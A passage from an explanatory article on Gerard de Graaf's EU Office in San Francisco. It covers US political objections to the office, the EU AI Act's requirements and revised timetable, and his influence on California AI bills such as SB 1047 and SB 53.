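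Washington politicians were the third group. De Graaf thought most of them probably wanted to regulate the big companies but disagreed on how. He repeated a joke that Republicans wanted social media to keep everything up and Democrats wanted it to take everything down. He told those who accused the EU of targeting American companies that the rules applied only to business done in the EU. At the time, he described such accusations as occasional. He had ranked his audiences roughly by how much contact he had with them, and Washington politicians, whom he saw least, have since caused him the most trouble.

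In the same interview he called the office "a pilot" and said that if it worked, the EU might consider others in countries with large technology centres, such as India and China. The EU doesn't appear to have opened one in either country. Its page about the San Francisco office mentioned none there in late November 2026. That month Koopmans (2026) asked in *Het wordt tijd voor een diplomatieke post aan het Hof van Elon* ("It is time for a diplomatic post at the Court of Elon") why governments send an ambassador to the pope but no permanent representative to the headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

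### Does the office enforce EU law in California?

In July 2022, before he moved, de Graaf told Euractiv that the EU's "role is to try and facilitate the implementation and the compliance" of American companies with European rules, a remark his critics could cite. The EU's announcement that September did not mention compliance. The same month, the think tank CEPA wrote that he had come to California "to help enforce" the two laws, but de Graaf denied this. "We are not here to police," he told MLex. "We are not here to enforce. We are not here to write fines."

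Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, did not believe this. In a letter to de Graaf of 22 August 2023, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) published, he wrote that the EU appeared to have opened the office mainly as "a regulatory enforcement bureau on U.S. soil". His evidence was as follows:

- The office opened six weeks after the Council approved the DMA and about a month before it approved the DSA.
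- The EU had chosen a head who was the laws' "chief architect and head cheerleader".
- It was recruiting young Europeans "passionate about digital policies and tech regulation" instead of experienced diplomats.
- The office had soon held a briefing on the DMA, and its staff were reportedly meeting lawmakers in California and Washington state.
- De Graaf had said in July 2022 that he would facilitate compliance.

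Cruz asked seven questions and gave de Graaf two weeks to answer. He asked what the office had done to further the DSA and the DMA. He also wanted the names of everyone it had met from federal and state government and from American companies, with the date and purpose of each meeting. He demanded all its communications with companies and officials about seven EU laws and policies, including the AI Act.

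If the EU replied, neither side seems to have published the reply. Cruz was in the minority and could not compel a reply by himself. In 1972, Congress had also given the delegation full diplomatic status, which normally protects a mission's files from the host government.

Most of Cruz's facts were right, but he wrote that the EU had never before opened a second office in a country where it already had a delegation, overlooking the one on Montgomery Street. His facts show that the EU opened de Graaf's office with the DSA and the DMA in mind, which de Graaf had never hidden. They do not show that the office enforced either law. Enforcement means opening cases, demanding documents and imposing fines. DG CNECT does this for the largest platforms under the DSA, and shares the job with the competition department under the DMA. De Graaf expected about 100 people in Brussels to work on enforcing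 the two laws, and his own team of five could do none of these things. He told EU Cyber Direct that the office was "not a sheriff outpost" but would support the enforcers.

The word "support" leaves some room for suspicion, though, because a company that tells de Graaf how few moderators it has in Poland is also telling the Commission. The R Street Institute's *Eurocrats plot to hobble US AI leadership on our own shores* cited an advertisement for an AI policy officer in San Francisco, who would "monitor developments relevant to compliance" with the AI Act. Such monitoring is closer to supervision than a public briefing on a law is. Still, a company can legally decline to meet de Graaf, while refusing a formal request from Brussels can lead to a fine. The office is best described as a place where the Commission gathers information and gives advice, some of which helps it enforce its laws.

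Other critics objected less to the office's powers than to the laws it was promoting. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Welcome to the EU-California Anti-Tech Alliance* (2023), published eight days after Cruz's letter, called the DSA and the DMA "protectionist regulations designed to punish American tech giants". It objected above all to de Graaf's contacts with state officials. RealClearMarkets' *The EU's San Francisco Office For Attacking Silicon Valley* (2023) argued that the EU wanted money, and calculated that DMA fines could cost five American companies more than $150 billion. That figure assumes the maximum fine for all five. The first fines totaled €700 million, roughly half a percent of that amount.

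### The post since 2025

The dispute became much more serious after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and Cruz became chairman of the commerce committee. Jim Jordan, chair of the House Judiciary Committee, spent much of that year attacking the DSA as censorship. Tech Policy Press' *How US Officials Are Pressuring Europe Over Its Platform Regulations* quotes a Commission spokesperson calling the charge "completely unfounded". In December 2025 the State Department barred Breton, who had inaugurated de Graaf's office two and a half years earlier, from entering the United States because of his role in the DSA. Breton had left the Commission by then, and the ban did not extend to serving officials like de Graaf, who had also helped prepare the law.

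Relations worsened again in early 2026, when Trump tried to take over Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark. *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) described this as a turning point for European officials. In June the Commission proposed a package to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Scott also found that the two sides' policies on AI and children's online safety were moving closer, but that distrust had made cooperation on them a "non-starter" for now. Virkkunen was more upbeat in Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026), playing down the gap and pointing to the role of American courts.

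De Graaf lost part of his original job when the Trade and Technology Council went dormant after Trump's return. The office was supposed to advance the work of the council, which held its last ministerial meeting under President Biden in April 2024. The EEAS page about the office still lists that work as one of its aims.

The office has continued its other work, holding at least four "Brussels to the Bay" sessions between January and May 2026, compared with five in all of 2024. The January session was about the DMA, with a speaker from Yelp, the review site that has complained for years about how Google ranks its own services. In March, officials from the Commission and Europol discussed cybersecurity.

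The two spring sessions focused instead on simplifying EU rules. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, came in April to explain how the EU was simplifying its digital rules and to present "EU Inc.", a plan for a single set of company rules for start-ups across the EU. Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, met about 100 European founders, investors and others at the office in May and talked about cutting administrative burdens. De Graaf had come in 2022 to tell American companies about new rules, but by 2026 he was hosting politicians who wanted to tell Europeans in California that there would be fewer rules. The change began in Brussels, where competitiveness had become the priority, but the new message is also easier to deliver in the United States under Trump.

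De Graaf very probably still holds the post. The EEAS page listed him as head of the office on 25 November 2026, but it seems carelessly maintained, since it calls his appointment "recent", dates the 2022 conclusions on digital diplomacy to 2021 and puts Metsola's visit in both 2025 and 2026. The EEAS's *President of the European Parliament Roberta Metsola in San Francisco* is firmer evidence, as it records that he opened her meeting on 27 May 2026 as head of the office. He has been there for more than four years, slightly longer than his first posting to the United States.

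## Explaining the AI Act to companies and lawmakers in California

When de Graaf moved to San Francisco, the AI Act was still a proposal, which the Commission had published in April 2021. Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Until then, de Graaf spent much of his time explaining it, first to the companies it would bind and then to state lawmakers who were writing their own AI bills.

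### What the Act requires

The Act covers AI that companies sell or use in the EU, wherever they are based. For most AI, the duties depend on what people use it for.

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright. Nobody may use it for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them worse in unrelated matters. With narrow exceptions, schools and employers may not use AI to read people's emotions. The Act also bans some kinds of predictive policing.

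The longest part of the Act covers high-risk systems. Some of these are used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, granting public benefits or helping the police. Others are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must assess the risks, check the data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. Under lighter rules, companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and must label deepfakes. The Act places almost no requirements on most other AI, such as spam filters.

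General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, have no single use, so the Act has separate rules for them. Their makers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The maker of such a model must also test it for dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

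In 2026 the EU changed the timetable with an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The Council gave final approval in late June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
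| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

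The Commission can now demand access to the most advanced models, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when that power took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

### His part in writing it

De Graaf told a California Assembly committee in February 2024 that in Brussels he had worked on the DSA, the DMA "and also on the AI Act". The transcript is in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). His short biography on the website of the EU Office in San Francisco mentions computing standards and start-ups but not the Act.

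Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* names another official, Gabriele Mazzini, as the principal drafter inside the Commission. The proposal was led by a different directorate of DG CNECT from de Graaf's. Another director in the department would normally comment on such a draft, particularly where it touched his own platform laws, so de Graaf's remark is believable, but it doesn't make him one of the Act's authors.

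He had even less chance to shape the rules on general-purpose models. Peter Ide-Kostic, a European Parliament official whose account appears in Lin (2024), in *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, recalled that the Commission's 2021 draft did not address these models. Parliament decided to add rules for them mainly because of the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and by then de Graaf was in California.

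### His case for the Act

De Graaf told the Assembly committee that the Act was a product safety law and that the EU wanted AI to be as safe as a lawnmower or a dishwasher. Americans often told him that the EU regulated AI, and he would answer that it effectively regulated only 10% or 15% of it, because it regulated particular uses rather than the technology itself.

The percentage is close to the Commission's early estimate, but it counts applications, so a hiring tool that screens a million people counts the same as one that nobody buys. The claim about technology was already wrong when he made it, because the politicians had agreed on duties for general-purpose models that apply regardless of how the model is used. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) describe these provisions as a departure from the Act's original product-safety design in their guide for American lawyers.

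He also argued that the Act would help the AI industry grow. He said that about half of people don't trust AI much, and that a market won't grow very fast if half its potential customers distrust it. This argument is reasonable for products that buyers can't easily check, such as diagnostic software for hospitals. It is weaker for consumer products, since ChatGPT spread very quickly among people who told pollsters they were worried about AI.

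De Graaf told Miller (2024), in *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation*, "I always say it's bad rules that stifle innovation," and added that good rules often support it. Few people would disagree, so the question is whether the AI Act's rules are good or bad. Silicon Continent argues that they are bad, and notes that in 2024 American companies produced 40 large models, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three. The Act's duties for such models did not yet apply that year, so it can't have caused much of that gap. The delays are better evidence against the Act. The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready.

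His argument for compatible rules was more practical. AI companies sell the same product in many places, he said, and different rules in each make compliance complicated. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chaired the Assembly committee, made the same point about California's companies at the hearing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Davies, in *A big win for the EU?*, that international business would be much easier if the big AI centres all had somewhat aligned regulations. That is true if the alternative is several conflicting laws, but not if it is no Californian law. In that case, a company already following the AI Act gains nothing from a second law, however well it matches, and a start-up that sells only in the United States has a new law to follow.

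### Was the US AI Bill of Rights a "carbon copy"?

In his first year in California, de Graaf told EU Cyber Direct that the American AI Bill of Rights was a "carbon copy" of the AI Act, except that it was voluntary. He meant the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. It set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives.

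Both texts call for testing before release, checks for bias and some human involvement, and both cover decisions about jobs, schooling, credit and health care. But the Blueprint has no risk categories, list of banned uses or approval procedure for products. It goes further than the Act in saying that people should be able to opt out of an automated system and deal with a person where appropriate. The Act makes companies build in human oversight but gives no general right to opt out. The Blueprint also has a separate principle on privacy, which the EU mostly leaves to its data protection law.

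"Carbon copy" was therefore wrong, although de Graaf was right that the two governments had much the same concerns. He also played down the fact that the Blueprint was voluntary, which meant the Trump administration could abandon its approach in 2025 without a vote in Congress.

### Sacramento in 2024

De Graaf did not expect Congress to pass much. He told EU Cyber Direct that the states had "taken over regulatory leadership", and that many of them followed California, much as other countries followed Brussels. States had already followed California on privacy, the subject of his first posting to the United States. California passed its privacy law in 2018, the year the EU's took effect, and more than a dozen states later passed their own, according to a CalMatters story in Piedmont Exedra.

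The California Assembly's privacy committee invited de Graaf to its hearing on 27 February 2024, where he spoke about how state law should define AI. He shared the panel with Ashkan Soltani, head of the state's privacy agency. Assembly members had introduced more than 30 AI bills that year, and Bauer-Kahan wanted them to form a single framework.

A definition decides which systems a law covers at all. If two definitions are very different to begin with, de Graaf said later, "convergence or harmonization is almost impossible". The EU had based its own on that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Under it, an AI system infers from the input it receives how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, in pursuit of explicit or implicit objectives. De Graaf drew the committee's attention to two parts of this:

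- "Infers" keeps the law from covering every automated tool. A program that only applies rules a person wrote for it falls outside.
- "Implicit" matters because some of the California bills mentioned only objectives that humans had defined, and a system can pick up an objective from its training data that nobody wrote down.

That September Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2885, a Bauer-Kahan bill that put one definition of AI into several state laws. The definition includes both inference and "explicit or implicit objectives". De Graaf said his office had worked on it with Bauer-Kahan and with Tom Umberg, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee. This is the clearest case of California doing what he advised, though the state was already moving in that direction. Soltani told the same hearing that his agency's draft rules already followed the OECD closely, and Umberg said his committee had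 drawn on federal agencies and the OECD as well as the EU.

In April de Graaf went back to see Bauer-Kahan, Umberg, Senator Scott Wiener and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. It was at least the sixth trip to Sacramento by EU officials in two months. They discussed the draft bills, bias, risk assessments, advanced models and watermarks, and which issues to prioritize. De Graaf thought the legislature had too many bills and needed to "whittle" them down.

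His office also kept a map of the 43 states where lawmakers had introduced AI bills. In May 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a law resembling the EU's rules on high-risk systems. EU officials had given several presentations to a group of state lawmakers from around the country that helped shape the law. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, said the lawmakers' reasoning had always been that if the EU was doing it, they could too. Colorado postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

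### Did three bills add up to most of the AI Act?

De Graaf told CalMatters in May 2024 that three of the California bills together probably covered 70-80% of what the AI Act does.

| Bill | What it would have required | What the AI Act has in addition | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan) | Impact assessments for AI used in important decisions, for example on housing or health care; fines of $25,000 per violation for discriminatory AI | Rules for police use and for AI inside products; duties on accuracy and security | A Senate committee cut it down to employment and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it |
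| SB 1047 (Wiener) | Safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut down models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Duties for smaller general-purpose models; risks other than catastrophes | Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| AB 3211 (Wicks) | Watermarks in AI-generated images and video, and labels on online platforms | Very little; the bill might have ended up stricter | The Senate did not take it up |

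His estimate is reasonable for the topics covered, since discrimination, advanced models and fake content are three of the Act's main concerns, but it is much too high for the duties imposed. None of the bills included the Act's list of banned uses, and none required a safety check before a high-risk system goes on sale, which de Graaf had presented as the core of the law.

SB 1047 also overlapped with the Act less than it seemed to. *Empires of Exceptionalism*, a paper by Lee-Makiyama and Lozano for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, notes that no model then met the bill's threshold, which was ten times the Act's. The bill dealt only with "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Uuk told Davies that systemic risk in the EU law was broader and included structural discrimination. But Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who worked on the Act, found the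 bill more detailed on advanced models and called it "a good update of the EU approach".

None of the three became law. AB 2930 mattered most to the estimate because it was the only one about high-risk decisions. It also met the widest opposition. According to KQED, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against it, as did nearly 100 companies from other industries, including Pfizer and the dating app Bumble.

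De Graaf still praised California in early September, when two of the bills had failed and SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision. He called the state a leader and said that what it had achieved in a year was "not an insignificant feat". Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research institute disagreed, saying the state's legislators were "certainly not leading the world" because they had put catastrophic risks ahead of everyday discrimination.

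Judged against the AI Act, Hanna's claim was more accurate, but de Graaf was partly right about the smaller bills. Newsom signed SB 942, which requires large AI companies to offer free tools for detecting AI-generated content and to put hidden markers in that content. He also signed AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. These requirements resemble duties in the AI Act, though de Graaf did not include either bill in his list of three.

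### Objections to the EU's influence

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano argue that the AI Act does not transfer to other legal systems. The EU needed it, they say, to stop 27 countries from passing conflicting laws and to restrain governments on a continent with a recent history of authoritarian rule. California has a different history and already has laws against most of the harms in question. For example, an insurer that discriminates by race breaks the law whether or not it uses AI.

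The argument against copying the whole Act is strong. Kaminski and Selbst also warn that the Act relies on institutions unfamiliar to many Americans. But Lee-Makiyama and Lozano's example of a failed transplant is SB 1047, which they describe as far narrower than the Act and aimed at different dangers. AB 2930 would have tested their argument better, because it addressed discrimination, which American law already prohibits, and would have had companies look for it before anyone had to sue.

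Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a technology industry association, objected more bluntly, saying in eNCA's *California looks to Europe to rein in AI* that the European approach was "that we must ban the technology". This is false, because the Act bans only a short list of uses.

Others object to any foreign government helping to write state law. Senator Cruz demanded a list of the office's meetings with state officials in 2023, before most of this work began. De Graaf's testimony is easy to defend, since a committee invited him and anyone could watch. The private meetings are harder to defend, because the EU was advising on rules for companies that it also regulates and can fine, and California's voters have no say over EU officials. Still, companies were lobbying the same lawmakers with far more people and money, and the lawmakers were free to ignore de Graaf.

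De Graaf told Miller that the EU learns from California too: "It's not just a one-way street." But by then the EU had finished the text of the Act, so California could influence only the later guidance. Some ideas do seem to have reached the EU this way. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had publicly supported SB 1047, later chaired work on the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how makers of general-purpose models can comply. Nothing suggests that de Graaf arranged Bengio's appointment.

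### SB 53 and the federal push against state laws

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a milder bill without SB 1047's outside audits and shutdown requirement, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* calls it the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that developers must also publish a report before releasing an advanced model and notify the state's emergency services office of critical safety incidents.

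George, Dahl and colleagues, lawyers at Freshfields, describe SB 53 as narrower than the AI Act but overlapping with it on transparency, governance and incident reporting. The overlap is with the Act's systemic-risk rules, which make up a handful of its 113 articles. De Graaf left these rules out when he described the Act as a law about uses of AI. There is no public sign that he worked on SB 53, but his office held a session on the Code of Practice at which speakers also discussed SB 53. Bengio spoke and a member of de Graaf's staff moderated, according to *Brussels to the Bay*, from the EU Office in San Francisco.

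Meanwhile, federal politicians were trying to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Cruz championed the idea in the Senate, which rejected it 99 to 1 in July. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Supporters of the ban argued, much as de Graaf did, that companies suffer when every state has different rules. The EU had overridden its member states' rules for that reason, but it replaced them with a common law, while the House would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a general AI law. Congress had still not passed broad AI rules in September 2026, when Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Axios (2026) that American safeguards were emerging through state laws and the courts.

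### His statements since 2025

De Graaf has left little on record about AI since 2024. The Commonwealth Club's *Beyond the Myth* (2025) lists him as a speaker in San Francisco on 6 October 2025, a week after Newsom signed SB 53. The subject was how regulation "fuels smarter innovation", and the other panellists included a Microsoft manager and a critic of regulation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The announcement does not report what he said. There seem to be no published quotations from him in 2025 or 2026 about the delays to the AI Act or about severe risks from advanced models. He may well have discussed both at events, and an envoy could hardly criticise a delay that the Commission had proposed.

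The delay is awkward for de Graaf because he had told the Assembly committee that predictability was "critical" when developers were investing so much. The EU then moved its main deadline less than a week before it was due to take effect. He could reply that enforcing duties without the standards to explain them would have been a bad rule by his own definition. The closest he has come to a position on severe risks is his support in 2024 for SB 1047 as one of the three bills that mattered most.
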